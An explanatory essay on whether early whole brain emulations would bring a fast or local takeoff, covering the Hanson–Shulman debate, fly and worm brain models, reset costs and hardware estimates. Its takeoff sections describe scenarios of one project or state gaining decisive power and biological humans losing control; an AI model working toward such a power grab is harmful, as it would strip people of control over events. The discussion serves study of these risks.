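# Would early whole brain emulations cause a fast takeoff or gradual economic integration?

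## What is the dispute about?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think and work much as that brain did. Nobody has made one of a human or any other mammal. If someone made a human emulation that could hold a job, employers could copy it like a file. A small group of economists, philosophers and computer scientists has argued since the 1990s about what would happen next. Some foresee an economy that doubles every few weeks. Some fear that one project or government would leave all others behind. A milder possibility is that emulations would take jobs, borrow money and pay rent alongside everyone else. These expectations are compatible, but the dispute is easier to follow if they are considered separately.

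### Emulation and simulation

The usual definition comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They borrowed the word "emulation" from computer science, where one machine emulates another by reproducing its low-level operations, as when a modern laptop runs programs written for an obsolete computer. They use "simulation" for a model that reproduces a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail.

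They put the strict version in symbols. Suppose a brain has a state x(t) at time t, receives inputs I and produces outputs O. A rule f changes its state and a rule g turns its state into output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

The computer model has its own state X, and rules F and G in place of f and g. It simulates the brain if, when started from nearly the same state and given the same inputs, it produces nearly the same outputs. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. This condition rules out models whose outputs match only because G was chosen to make them match.

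Requiring an emulation to match the brain's behavior exactly would be too strict. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until the two systems behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. By this test, an emulation of an accountant has to do the books in a way that she might have done them, but it does not have to predict what she will say next Tuesday.

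The distinction matters more now that software can imitate people from their writing. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model learns the diarist's style and opinions and can write convincing new entries, but a diary contains far too little information to specify the diarist's brain. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it. An employer would see the same difference whenever the work involved something the diary didn't cover.

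How close a copy has to be depends on the purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom describe levels of success, from a parts list of the brain, through a model that shows generic human behaviour, to one that keeps most of an individual's memories and skills. Near the top is an emulation that can fill a social role, for example by doing every task in a normal human job. They think this level needs no strong metaphysical assumptions, and they list consciousness and personal identity as separate achievements. People can therefore debate the economic effects without settling whether an emulation feels anything, although the answer would matter a great deal to how they ought to treat it.

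### What making one would take

Hanson (2012) is the economist who has written most about whole brain emulation. In his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, he says it requires a way to scan brain tissue in fine spatial and chemical detail, good models of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a great deal of fast parallel computing.

In outline, technicians would preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software would trace each neuron from slice to slice, find the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other), sort the cells into types and estimate how each one responds to its inputs. This would produce a database of parts and connections. A computer would then update all the parts from moment to moment, while a simulated or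 robotic body supplied sights and sounds and carried out movements. The procedure destroys the brain, so the first person emulated would have to be dead already or willing to lose their original brain.

Researchers have not settled how much detail the model needs. Most participants at the workshop behind the 2008 roadmap thought it would fall somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside parts of cells. They thought this would take images with a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the idea that below some size, fine details don't matter to what the brain does at larger scales. They say that whole brain emulation is infeasible if this assumption is false.

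In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues put more emphasis on recording living brain activity. They count it as a core capability in its own right because a wiring diagram leaves much about the cells' behaviour undetermined, and nobody can yet reliably infer that behaviour from the diagram. Complete wiring diagrams exist only for small animals, such as a worm and the fruit fly, and computer models of these animals reproduce some of their behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues guess that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

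The builders of an emulation need to know the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts affect each other, but they don't need to understand intelligence, such as why the whole brain can do algebra. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared this to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer who knows the language can do without knowing how the program works.

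This bears on the speed of the transition. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of a later book by Bostrom, one participant argued that most technologies improve smoothly, but that emulation would amount to stealing a finished design from nature. The participant compared it to a civilisation that keeps advanced nanotechnology in a locked room, where years of progress in picking locks yield no nanotechnology until the door opens and all of it becomes available at once. Another participant replied that the contrast is less sharp, because researchers can learn useful principles from brains, and reduce the computing power needed to copy them, well before they can copy a whole one. That seems right, but a model that is almost good enough may still be worth very little as a worker, since Hanson expected most models that fell slightly short to go mad.

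The outcome also depends on which of the required technologies arrives last. If computers keep getting cheaper while scanning or cell modelling lags behind, the hardware to run an emulation fast or to run many copies will already exist when the first one works. Hanson drew this conclusion in 1994 and used it to argue against delay, saying that a later transition would be more sudden and more unequal.

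### An unusual kind of worker

Training a human lawyer takes a couple of decades and produces one lawyer. In a 1994 essay, Hanson considers a lawyer who is an emulation. She can borrow the price of a second computer and run a copy of herself on it. The copy starts work at once with all her training and repays the loan from its fees. Another copy is worth making as long as fees exceed the cost of hardware plus the minimum she needs to find life worth living. A few lawyers who reason this way would be enough to push fees down close to that level, and a large share of all contract lawyers could end up as copies of the same person.

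An emulation's state is data, so its operator can also save it and return to it later. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman, then a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, noted how much a person's output varies with tiredness, boredom and distraction. An employer could save an emulation at its best moment of the day, start a fresh copy from that moment for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour or so. Apart from any objection to the deletions themselves, the drawback is that whatever the deleted copies learned is lost. Hanson describes a plumber who splits into a thousand copies each morning. Each copy does two hours of plumbing, and then all but one of them end. The survivor remembers an easy life of two-hour days,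 although nearly all the hours that he and his copies live through are working hours.

Emulations could also run at different speeds. Hanson assumes that the cost of running one rises roughly in proportion to its speed over a very wide range, so a firm could choose between one worker at a thousand times human speed and a thousand workers at human speed for about the same cost. He imagines a company of 341 people replacing its top 21 managers with a single manager who runs 21 times faster, which removes the need for meetings among them. An emulation that is no longer useful could retire at a thousandth of normal speed for about a thousandth of the cost, and a stopped one would need only storage.

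At present, factories can produce equipment quickly but nobody can produce skilled people quickly, and each extra piece of equipment adds less when there are no extra people to use it. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that emulations would remove this limit, provided that they work and are cheap.

### The debate since 1994

Hanson's essay, published in the magazine *Extropy* in 1994, assumes, as its title suggests, that emulation arrives before anyone manages to write software with human-level intelligence. He predicted a "sharp transition", with a population explosion among emulations, falling wages and rising total wealth. The 2008 roadmap cited him and said that the economic impact of copyable brains could be immense, but its workshop had deliberately kept to technical questions. In November of that year, Hanson was arguing on the blog *Overcoming Bias* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an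 AI theorist, over whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world. Hanson turned to emulations as the case he understood best. Carl Shulman answered him in the comments and, on the same day, in a post of his own. Most later arguments about emulation and takeoff go back to this exchange, which is in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

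Shulman developed his side in a 2010 paper, arguing that copies of one person, willing to be deleted for the sake of shared aims, could act together more closely than any human group, and that a nation or alliance built on them might come to dominate the world. Hanson replied in a long post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, treating the paper as support for Yudkowsky's view that a single powerful mind will soon rule. He then worked out his own scenario in *The Age of Em* (2016), which takes cheap emulations ("ems") as given and applies standard economics and other sciences to almost everything about their world, from city cooling to marriage.

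The engineering literature has developed separately from the economics. Zanichelli and colleagues describe microscopes, data volumes and simulation hardware in detail, and deliberately leave out ethical and social questions. A takeoff would begin in the period between where the engineers stop, before anyone employs an emulation, and where the economists start, with a working product. Emulations would exist in that period but might be costly, slow or unreliable, and it has received much less attention than the stages on either side.

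### Three meanings of "fast"

A "fast takeoff" can mean that total output grows very quickly, that one project or country pulls far ahead of the rest (a local takeoff), or that biological humans soon lose control of events. Hanson and Shulman agree about these outcomes more than the tone of their exchange suggests.

Hanson and Shulman hardly differ about growth. Hanson expects the world economy to double every few weeks once emulations are cheap, compared with about every 15 years now, and Shulman adopted similar figures from him.

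Hanson and Shulman mainly disagree about local takeoff. In a 2008 post, Hanson expected dozens of groups to enter the race once a billion dollars could buy a one per cent chance of success. News of the first working emulation would attract enormous investment, and he did not expect the leader to be much more than a year ahead. Costs would then fall through thousands of small improvements, which would leak to rivals or be discovered by them independently. The winner might become fabulously rich, and a leading nation might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but neither would rule it. Shulman replied that the first project with affordable emulations could set them to work on improving emulation, in numbers limited only by its computers. He also argued that no government that understood the stakes would leave such a project in private hands.

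Hanson's later, more detailed work settles less of this than one might expect. In the 2012 talk, he says he is describing the world after the transition has calmed down, and that he assumes competitive markets with little regulation because economists predict those best. He does not rule out concentrations of power. Because his account assumes many competitors, it is not evidence that there would be many.

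Growth and local takeoff are not wholly independent either. Hanson's lead of about a year applies to the period when emulations are still expensive. If a lead of that length somehow lasted until the economy was doubling every month, the leader would go through twelve doublings before its rivals began, enough to multiply an economy about four thousand times. How quickly secrets leak therefore matters more when growth is faster.

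Hanson and Shulman both expect wages to fall below what a human body needs, but they disagree about what would then happen to biological humans. Hanson thinks people who own land, shares or other assets could live as pensioners do now, because those assets would grow with the economy. He argues that societies do not kill retired people and take their savings because doing so would threaten institutions that everyone else relies on. In his 1994 essay, he recommends binding emulations into those same institutions, so that they live, work, lend and trade among ordinary people. Shulman doubted that self-interest would stop anyone from killing humans and taking their property once human labour was worth less than its upkeep. In the 2008 comments, he observed that most genocides of the previous hundred years had targeted minorities who were richer than their neighbours. He did not claim that peace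 was impossible, and he preferred treaties backed by inspection.

Hanson expects a sharp transition and wants emulations inside the common legal and financial order while it happens. This is what he means by "integration", which has little to do with slowness. Other combinations are possible. A state might keep a few thousand emulations in a secret laboratory and gain a decisive military lead while world output barely changed. A national project under firm human control could leave its own leaders very powerful and everyone else with no bargaining power. Biological humans could also lose their influence without a takeover, as their share of wealth and votes shrank over years of lawful trade. Hanson told readers who did not want to be copied to get used to the idea of leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

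## How dependable would the first emulations be, and how long could they run before a reset?

Hanson and Shulman both assume emulations that work reliably, such as a lawyer who can practise all week and remain recognisably herself. Nobody knows how to build one, and the first human emulation to do anything useful might run for only an afternoon before its thinking went wrong. How long it could run reliably affects the takeoff because it limits the jobs that emulations could fill. The direct evidence comes from models of much smaller animals.

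### Worms and flies

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, so modellers have had longer to work on it than on any other animal. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls, but its signals travel only from the neurons to the body. BAAIWorm, from 2024, adds feedback from the senses and reproduces the worm's zigzag path. Living worms also learn to approach smells that came with food and to avoid those that came with harm, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe, but neither model can do this.

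Emulating a worm is difficult partly because its wiring doesn't fully determine its behaviour. In 2023, Randi and colleagues measured how signals pass between more than 23,000 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicts, because neurons also release chemicals that act away from the synapses. In 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict a worm's neural activity for about 20 seconds. A worm emulation could still work after 20 seconds, since a model can stop matching a particular worm and still behave like a healthy one. But the result is one of the few measurements of how such predictions decay with time.

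In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model the same year. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals while slowly leaking charge, fires when it reaches a threshold, and starts again. The map showed which neurons connect and how many contacts each pair shares, but the researchers had to assume most of the rest. They relied on software to guess from the brain images which chemical each neuron releases, and used that to decide whether its connections excite or inhibit. They gave every neuron the same threshold and time constants because nobody can measure these cell by cell.

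When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through several steps to a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model also predicted which neurons along the way should matter, and the team tested such predictions in live flies by switching those neurons on with light. According to Троицкий вариант's *Муха на экране* ("The Fly on the Screen"), an article in a Russian science newspaper, experiments could check 164 of the model's predictions, and 91 per cent of them held up, or 84 per cent if the light experiments are excluded. That is impressive for a model with a single adjustable number, but the predictions concerned only feeding and antennal cleaning, so the 91 per cent doesn't measure how well the model captures the fly as a whole.

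In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more limited. The team, which included Shiu, joined his brain model to an existing model of the fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the software feeds signals from the virtual senses into the brain model, reads a few of its output neurons and turns their activity into commands such as "walk" or "turn". Separate controllers that can already move the legs carry out the commands. The team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron influences the body. Internal states, plasticity and learning are "largely missing".

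Neuroscientists objected to the word "uploaded". *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* pointed out that a short script with one rule for dust and another for sugar could have produced much the same video, because the body model already included walking and grooming. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord produce these movements, and Eon simulated none of them. Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, an adviser to Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Hanson, another adviser, reposted Hayworth's comment.

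Andregg answered that uploading comes in degrees. His critics replied that this would make Shiu's model a partial upload even before Eon worked on it, along with any other brain model built on real wiring. They wanted to reserve the word "upload" for an emulated fly that could run indefinitely and respond to new situations as the original would have. An employer would want an emulated accountant to meet much the same standard. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for agreed definitions and tests, which the field still lacks.

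Convincing movement is poor evidence in any case. Later in March, a group at the University of Washington connected the worm's wiring to the virtual fly body through a small network they had trained to imitate a fly's gait. The body walked well, even though a real fly uses more neurons to control its legs than the worm has in total.

Newer models include the nerve cord. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran a female fly's brain and nerve cord in a virtual body, without tuning the network to the task. The fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in a set of walled arenas, compared with 18 per cent when they shuffled the connections. A month later, Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the set-up and traced the navigation to a steering rule that Minnick and colleagues had written by hand.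 The network's only input to that rule was a number for how attractive the smell was. When Muñoz Arias held this number constant, a fly with shuffled wiring found as many food sources as an intact one, about 23 out of 32. Minnick and colleagues had said that their tests did not show that the network computed the turn.

Muñoz Arias also ran his own tests on two complete wiring maps, one from the same female and one from a male with more than 166,000 neurons. Both networks produced feeding responses to sugar, and the virtual fly's legs resisted a push, but neither network could coordinate all six legs. Without a trained flight controller, the virtual fly tipped over within a quarter of a second of free flight.

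Models of larger brains are much cruder. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes mouse models that cover only parts of the brain, such as 50,000 neurons of the visual cortex. A team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons in 2024, but had to guess the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time.

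None of these models reproduces an individual in a way that anyone could check. Each fly map comes from one animal, but researchers very rarely have both the wiring and the recorded activity of the same animal, so they can't tell whether a model shares its original's habits. In the two maps that Muñoz Arias tested, a looming shadow set off an escape signal in the male's network but never in the female's. He could not tell how much of this difference came from sex, individual variation or gaps in the maps. None of the models learns on its own as the living animal does, though Minnick and colleagues came closest by adding a single learning rule to their fly.

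### From milliseconds to weeks

An emulation has to reproduce processes that run at very different speeds. Signals pass through and between neurons in milliseconds, and physiologists have known the equations for these signals for decades and can check them against recordings. With use, a synapse becomes stronger or weaker for a few tenths of a second to several seconds. Long-term plasticity changes the strength of synapses over minutes and hours, and memories stabilize over the following days. Neurons grow new synapses and remove old ones over days and weeks.

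The slower processes depend on more of the cell's chemistry, including which genes are active and which proteins the cell is making. They are also harder to observe. The microscopes that show a synapse in enough detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can examine the same synapse again days later.

Mistakes in the slow rules therefore do little harm at first. An emulation with accurate fast signalling but a faulty rule for long-term plasticity might talk sensibly for its first ten minutes, because few of its synapses would have had time to change. After a day, the faulty rule would have altered a great many of them, so a short interview would reveal almost nothing about how the emulation would behave after a month.

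The simplest way to avoid a faulty learning rule is to run the emulation "frozen", without long-term plasticity. A frozen emulation can see, speak and reason from everything the scanned person knew. It can hold a sentence or a telephone number in mind, but it can't form lasting memories. It is usually compared to patients with a similar impairment, such as Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form new memories in 1953 when a surgeon removed parts of his brain to treat his epilepsy. He could still hold a conversation and do crosswords, but he didn't recognize the scientists who studied him from one meeting to the next.

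A frozen emulation would be worse off than Molaison in some ways. He got better at drawing in a mirror with practice, although he never remembered having practised. A frozen emulation would not improve even in that way. Living neurons also reduce their own sensitivity when other cells drive them too hard for too long, and a frozen network would lack this safeguard. In the fly work, when Minnick and colleagues used the synapses exactly as the map gave them, a faint smell set off a loop of activity, and two-thirds of the neurons that store smell memories kept firing after the smell had gone. The model had made one class of synapses several times too strong. In a human emulation, a mistake like this might cause something like a seizure.

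Estimates of how long a frozen emulation could keep behaving plausibly are little more than guesses, because nobody has ever seen a human brain work without any plasticity. Pessimists think it would last only a few minutes. Henry Molaison lived for 55 years after an operation that left him largely unable to form new memories, which suggests that a person can remain coherent without that ability, but he kept most of his other plasticity.

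### Slightly wrong learning rules

Minnick and colleagues' virtual fly shows on a small scale how a faulty model can affect learning. Certain synapses weakened whenever a punishment signal arrived while the neurons feeding them were active. Real flies learn to avoid smells in roughly this way, but their own neurons produce the signal, while here the experimenters supplied it. After training with a smell and the punishment together, none of 20 virtual flies went to the source of the smell. But none of the 20 flies given the punishment with no smell present went to the source either, so the result no longer looked like ordinary learning.

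The learning rule worked as intended, but most of the neurons it acted on were firing all the time, so the network treated every punishment as though a smell had accompanied it. An employer who saw only the first test would not have noticed this fault. When the team cut the overactive class of synapses to 15 per cent of its original strength, the flies learned properly. Those given the smell and the punishment together avoided the source of the smell, while all 20 given only the punishment still went to it.

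In humans, small chemical changes can affect mood, memory and thinking. Common antidepressants change how people process emotions, and benzodiazepines, prescribed for anxiety, make it harder to form new memories. People whose versions of the enzyme COMT differ by a single amino acid can differ measurably in how they think. Lost sleep interferes with storing memories, which involves making new proteins. An emulation's learning rules could easily be wrong by as much. Errors in fast signalling seem less harmful, since many people who lose a good deal of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore resemble someone on a drug they can't stop taking. It would be coherent and recognisable, but its mood, judgement or personality would gradually drift from the original's.

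The evidence only partly supports that argument. Benzodiazepines strengthen inhibitory signals between neurons, so a change in fast signalling can damage memory too. COMT has at most a small effect on test scores. Still, the examples show that small chemical differences can change how a person feels and learns without stopping them from functioning.

An imperfect emulation might still be dependable enough to employ. Millions of people work while taking antidepressants, and if an emulated accountant were no more altered than they are, clients might never notice. Employers also wouldn't need an emulation to match the scanned person, as long as it did the job. Its makers could try many versions of the learning rules and keep the one that worked best, although each failed version might be a person in distress.

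A first attempt at human learning rules would probably contain many errors at once, and some combinations could produce states that no living brain ever enters. The relaxed view assumes that the errors would be like those of a familiar drug, but a drug makes one change to an otherwise working brain, which partly compensates for it. Hanson's 1994 warning that most near misses would go mad was about this kind of failure.

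Whether errors in an emulation cause mild impairment or breakdown might depend on whether they push its traits in random directions or always the same way, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an emulation becomes unfit for work once some trait, such as caution, has moved by D from where it began. If the errors push the trait in a random direction each hour, with a typical size of s, it will have moved by about s√t after t hours, so the emulation lasts about (D/s)² hours. If the errors always push the same way, it lasts only D/s hours. If s is one per cent of D, the emulation lasts about 10,000 hours with random errors, or five years of full-time work, but only 100 hours with consistent errors, or two and a half weeks. Sleep, habit and conversation might correct some of the drift in both cases. A wrong learning rule is more likely to push consistently than randomly, because it repeats the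 same mistake every time it acts.

### Ageing and distress

An emulation with perfect rules might still get worse with time. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that minds become less flexible as they gain experience, and he expects emulations to stop being competitive after a career of perhaps one or two subjective centuries. Their simulated cells need not age, but he thinks part of human mental ageing comes from experience itself. People get worse at solving unfamiliar problems from early adulthood, even while their knowledge keeps growing. He also points to other complicated systems that adapt to their surroundings, such as computer programs, which become harder to change as modifications pile up.

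This evidence is suggestive at best. Everyone who has gained 50 years of experience has also had 50 years of bodily ageing, so ordinary human data can't easily separate their effects. Brains also differ from software that engineers have patched in a hurry. Still, even if Hanson's estimate were ten times too high, an emulation would have a career of ten or twenty years, so this kind of decline would hardly limit the first emulations.

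Distress could limit them much sooner. A newly started emulation would have to take in that its original body was dead, that it might never touch its family again and that somebody else controlled whether it kept running. It might have few people to talk to, especially if it ran at a different speed from everyone it knew. Prisoners in long solitary confinement often deteriorate badly even though their neurons follow the normal rules, so an accurate emulation could deteriorate too. A healthy emulation could also refuse to work.

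These causes of decline need different remedies. Fixing errors in the model requires better neuroscience. If the problem is ageing, the operator can restore a younger saved state. A distressed emulation needs company, rest, honest treatment and some say in its work. An operator who knew only that performance collapsed on the third day might easily choose the wrong remedy.

Operators could use copies to test whether an emulation fails because of distress or because of a flaw in the model. They could start several from the same saved state and give some of them friends, varied work and time off. If those copies lasted much longer than the rest, distress would be the likely cause. If every copy developed the same odd belief after running for about the same time, whatever its circumstances, a flaw in the model would be the more likely cause. Such tests take as long as the runs they examine, which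 could slow improvements to the technology.

### What a reset costs

If an emulation works well for only a day, its operator can stop it each evening and restart it from the state saved that morning. In "Lena", a short story by qntm, operators do this repeatedly to a scanned man, and hard-worked copies of him break down within a year or two.

Each restart costs time, because the emulation has to find out what its job is and what has happened since its state was saved. If a run lasts T hours and this briefing takes b hours, the productive share of the run is:

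(T − b)/T

If an emulation runs for 8 hours and spends one of them being briefed, 87.5 per cent of its run is productive. Each productive hour then costs 8/7 as much as it would without the briefing, or about 14 per cent more, which is tolerable. If it needed six hours of briefing, only a quarter of its run would be productive, and each productive hour would cost four times as much as it would without the briefing.

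The briefing times in this table are illustrative guesses.

| Job | Briefing | 1-hour run | 8-hour run | 40-hour run | 1,000-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a letter | 10 minutes | 83% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Checking a contract in a familiar field | 1 hour | none | 87.5% | 97.5% | over 99% |
| Finding a fault in an unfamiliar program | 8 hours | impossible | none | 80% | 99% |
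| Taking over a research project | 200 hours | impossible | impossible | impossible | 80% |

To do a job, an emulation must run for longer than it takes to brief it, and this matters more than the exact percentages. An emulation reliable for eight hours could do a lot of translation and contract work, but it could not take over a research project, however cheap computers became.

Resets also have an advantage, because they allow Shulman's method of starting every copy from its best moment of the day. If a rested worker produces g times as much per hour as the same person averages over a normal day, resetting increases output whenever g is larger than T/(T − b), where T is the length of the run and b is the time spent on briefing. For the 8-hour run with an hour of briefing, the rested worker would have to be over 14 per cent more productive than average. Many people would probably exceed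 that on work that needs close attention. Short runs might therefore be the best way to use an emulation for some jobs, even if it could run for years.

Hanson uses the term "spur" for a copy that is started for one short task and is then ended or retired. Spurs suit separate tasks whose results others can use without knowing how the worker reached them, such as giving a second opinion on a medical scan, checking one step of a proof, or repairing one section of a program. A firm could run a hundred spurs at once and compare their answers, but they would tend to share the same blind spots, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred different people.

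Other jobs depend on memories that build up over months. A manager remembers who promised what and who tends to exaggerate. A barrister in the second year of a case knows which line of argument has already failed. Therapists, diplomats and salespeople rely on relationships, and clients may not want to start over each day. A researcher who forgets each day's failed approaches will repeat them. The formula understates the loss in these jobs because it counts every hour after the briefing as equally valuable, whereas people usually become much better at such work over months.

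### Notes and saved states

The obvious way to carry information across a reset is to keep notes. At 250 words a minute, an hour of reading covers about 15,000 words, which is enough for the main facts of a case and yesterday's decisions. But notes contain only what their writer thought worth recording, and they are a poor way to pass on skills such as playing the violin. Mistakes also persist, because a copy has no memory to check the notes against. A frozen emulation would be worse off, because it might forget the beginning of a long briefing by the end. It would have to keep its notes in view and consult them constantly, much as people with severe amnesia do.

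A better method is to brief the emulation once, save it in its trained state and start every later copy from there. In the 8-hour example, training takes the first hour, and each copy then has seven good hours left. If N copies start from the saved state, the productive share of all the time used is:

7N/(1 + 7N)

The figure is 87.5 per cent for one copy, as before, 98.6 per cent for ten and 99.9 per cent for a hundred. The same method works for much longer training, provided that the emulation stays reliable throughout. It could also make frozen emulations more useful. An operator could leave long-term plasticity on while the emulation learned a job, save the result, and turn plasticity off in copies that did short tasks. The training would have to finish before errors in the learning rules did much damage.

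Saving an emulation's state preserves any harm along with what it has learned. If an emulation drifts out of its useful range after 150 hours, nobody can save a good copy of it with 200 hours of training. Each reload from hour 140 gives a trained worker with ten reliable hours left. Ageing and distress are preserved too, so a worker saved while in despair is still in despair when reloaded.

Saved knowledge also goes out of date. Suppose an emulation is reliable for 1,000 hours in total. It spends 200 of them learning a job, and its operator then runs it for 20 hours each month to update its knowledge and saves it again. After 38 updates, a little over three years later, each copy has only 40 reliable hours left for work. The operator then has to go back to an early state and repeat the training, with more to teach each time. Operators could delay this by updating only what a task required.

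Copies that start from the same state cannot easily combine what they learn. If a firm has ten copies each spend a day with a different client, each copy remembers only its own day. Merging these memories would mean working out which changes in the synapses encode which lesson, and nobody knows how to do that. The copies can write reports for one another, or the firm can keep one copy and lose what the other nine learned.

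Emulations that could work reliably for only a day at a time could therefore take over a large volume of work without taking over many whole jobs. Biological humans would still have to remember the firm's earlier work, decide what needed doing, divide it into tasks and combine the results. Their time would limit how many emulations the firm could use. Wages for separable work such as translation could fall quickly, while the people who kept track of longer projects became more valuable. That would favour a gradual start, but only while emulations had to stop after a day. If a better learning rule extended the run from a day to a year, emulations that already knew the work could start competing for the remaining jobs almost at once.

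## How much hardware would one emulation need, and how fast could it think?

An emulation that stays reliable for eight hours is useful only if somebody can afford to run it that long. To estimate the cost, researchers start by counting the brain's parts and guessing how much computation each one needs. The 2008 roadmap gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on how much biological detail matters. Zanichelli and colleagues still call the requirement "radically uncertain".

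### Counting the operations

Zanichelli and colleagues analyze two scenarios. In the simpler one, each neuron works much as in Shiu's fly model. In the more detailed one, each neuron has five connected compartments, so its branches can do some processing separately. Each compartment follows the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track the flow of charged particles through the cell membrane. Synapses in this scenario also weaken with use and recover within seconds. Neither scenario includes long-term plasticity, so both describe frozen emulations.

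The computer moves the whole brain forward in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps a second. A detailed neuron takes about 345 operations per step and a detailed synapse about 8. These unit costs come from the data files behind the report, as quoted in a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. With 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses, the sum is:

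Neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

Synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8.0 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.36 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹, and synapses account for 98 per cent of it. The online summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) rounds this to 10¹⁹ and adds a memory requirement of one to three petabytes (one to three million gigabytes).

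The simpler neuron needs 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, so all 86 billion would need between 3.4 × 10¹⁴ and 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly a hundred to a thousand times less than the detailed neurons. The total for neurons and synapses falls by much less, because the computer must still visit every synapse at every step. If each visit took a single operation, the synapses alone would need 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, an eighth of the total for the detailed model.

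Several of these inputs could be badly off. The number of synapses matters most and is poorly known. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on the human-scale simulation from Fudan University, puts it at a thousand trillion, which would multiply the total by six. Some neuron models use hundreds of compartments instead of five. Both scenarios also leave out the chemicals that adjust whole regions of the brain at once and the glial cells that surround neurons. A table from the 2008 roadmap, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, gives 10¹⁸ operations a second for simple spiking neurons, 10²² for detailed electrical models and 10²⁵ for models that track the cell's chemistry. The detailed scenario of 2025 therefore assumes relatively little computation.

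Hardware needs are usually measured in Nvidia H100s, chips made mainly for AI. An H100's general-purpose circuits perform about 67 trillion operations a second, so a detailed emulation needing 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second would occupy about 209,000 chips. The chip's advertised peak is much higher, but it applies to circuits that multiply large, dense tables of numbers. AI models consist largely of such tables, whereas brain wiring is sparse and irregular. Zanichelli and colleagues compare their figures with Colossus, a cluster that xAI built with 100,000 H100s and a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations a second. At that peak, Colossus could run seven detailed emulations, but its general-purpose circuits could run only about half of one, or nearly one with less precise numbers.

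### Moving the data

Reading memory may require more hardware than doing the arithmetic. Each detailed synapse needs about 16 bytes to record its present state, which comes to 2.7 petabytes for the brain. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the emulation would take 34,000 chips. If the computer updates every synapse at every step, it also has to read all 2.7 petabytes 10,000 times a second. An H100 can read about three terabytes a second, so this would take nine million chips. Reusing data that is already close to the processor might reduce this to 900,000, still over four times the number needed for the arithmetic.

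This imbalance has been growing for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by 1.4. In 2004, Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, has 540 times as much, but its processors are 42,400 times as fast. When Sandberg (2014) modeled when emulation might arrive, in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, he counted only processing because he assumed storage would be sufficient many years sooner. That may be true of disks, but an emulation needs its synapses in fast memory.

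But most of the reading is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire perhaps one to five times a second, so in nearly all of its 10,000 updates a synapse is only fading back towards rest. The fading follows a known curve, so a program can skip those updates. When a signal arrives, the program checks how long ago the last one came, calculates how far the synapse has recovered, and applies the new signal. This takes about 100 operations. At one signal a second, 100 operations replace 80,000, an 800-fold reduction. At three signals a second, the reduction is about 270-fold.

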